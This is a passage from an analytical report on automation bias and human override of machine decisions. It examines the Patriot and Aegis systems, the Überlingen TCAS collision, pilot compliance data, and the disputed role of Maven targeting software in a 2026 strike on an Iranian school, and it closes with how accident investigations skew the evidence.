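CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two services used similar technology differently, and CSET concludes that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation. This fits the Tornado inquiry's findings about training. But the two systems had different roles, and the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, so a few accidents can't show which service's approach produces fewer errors.

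Better supervision also can't fix every fault. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes several military accidents to poor contact between software developers and users. In 1991 a Patriot battery lost precision in tracking incoming missiles because its computer had been running too long. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The power to veto the system's decisions would not have helped the crew, because the system had not proposed any action.

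### The collision over Überlingen, 2002

A clear case of people rejecting a correct machine instruction comes from civil aviation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

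The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the conflict, but the crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated the order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

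The descent failed because the other crew was following the machine's instructions, not because descending was a bad manoeuvre in itself. In the override condition, this means a low *s*. The same could happen to a commander who changes one unit's part in a machine-written plan while the other units carry on with theirs.

The crew also had a reason to trust the controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The accident is therefore a good example of people following a familiar authority instead of a correct instruction. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar solutions, since climbing is an ordinary manoeuvre. The controller was also working alone, with some equipment out of service, and gave the crew the wrong direction for the other aircraft.

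In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots can still override TCAS because of an imminent stall, for example, which is like the broken leg in Meehl's example of a fact that justifies overriding a formula. A controller's disagreement is no longer a reason to override it. Engineers later improved the system's ability to reverse its instructions when one crew isn't following them.

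Pilots don't always follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS, even when a rule requires them to. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that in radar data from the Boston area, only 13% of pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In 63% of cases pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

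TCAS gives many instructions to aircraft that would have passed each other safely, and some pilots may have been able to see the other aircraft, so the 24% is not the rate at which pilots wrongly rejected instructions needed to prevent a collision. But a pilot can easily mistake another aircraft for the one that triggered the instruction, and pilots who have often ignored instructions without consequences are poorly prepared for the rare occasion when they need to follow one to avoid a collision.

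### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts run as high as 175. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault.

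Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the strike relied on old targeting data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military's target databases were flawed and that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

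The role of AI is disputed. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the software combined intelligence from many sources and generated courses of action for strike units. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and planners could have prepared targets in advance.

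Critics blame over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths in the campaign, but sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reject this explanation for the Minab school strike. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) groups the strike with earlier American mistakes, including one that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015.

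These explanations overlap. Software can work as its makers intended and still produce a wrong target by accurately passing on an old record. A faster pace then leaves people less time to find the note that would correct the error. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them more than four months after the strike. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an official said that independent findings reached US Central Command in April and that the failures went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked in March whether AI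 had a role, Central Command declined to comment.

The public doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike or whether anyone objected, so it is too early to call Minab a case of automation bias. If the software proposed the target, an approver who checked it against the same database would have found nothing wrong, though someone with a recent map might have noticed a problem. Some targeting experts suggest having software compare targets with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, which would use the software to catch errors in human records.

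### The cases nobody investigates

These investigations show mechanisms that a table of error rates would miss, such as a real signal attributed to the wrong aircraft. They can't show how common each mechanism is, because investigators usually start with a disaster. Suppose a hypothetical machine makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Its supervisor catches 80 of the errors but also vetoes 99 correct decisions. If half of the 20 missed errors and about 3% of the false vetoes end in disaster, investigators would see 10 disasters from missed errors and about 3 from false vetoes, even though false vetoes were about five times as common.

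| Supervisor's action | Number of cases | Disasters to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong decision | 20 | 10 |
| Overrides a wrong decision | 80 | 0 |
| Overrides a correct decision | 99 | 3 |

This supervisor made five times as many false vetoes as errors of trust, but someone who read only the 13 accident reports would conclude that supervisors mostly err by trusting the machine. The supervisor's 80 correct overrides prevented about 40 disasters, but the reports cover only accidents that happened, including three caused by overrides.

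A correct override can remain unknown for years, even when the stakes are enormous. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A commander's refusal of a good but unorthodox plan is even less likely to be noticed, because nobody has a reason to investigate an ordinary battle.

The *Vincennes* investigation happened to record one correct judgment. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner, and the frigate's captain decided that the aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because the airliner wasn't heading straight for his ship. But nobody would have asked him about the airliner if the *Vincennes* hadn't shot it down.

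Routine records can mislead in a similar way. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, but only two of those challenges were to airliners. Crews presumably recognized most airliners and had no reason to challenge them, so the count of challenges makes airliners look rare and omits the crews' correct decisions.

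The radar study of TCAS avoided much of this problem by including alerts after which nothing went wrong. Militaries could do the same by recording every machine recommendation and the crew's response, then reviewing a random sample whatever the outcome. They would still have to estimate what would have happened if the crew had decided differently.
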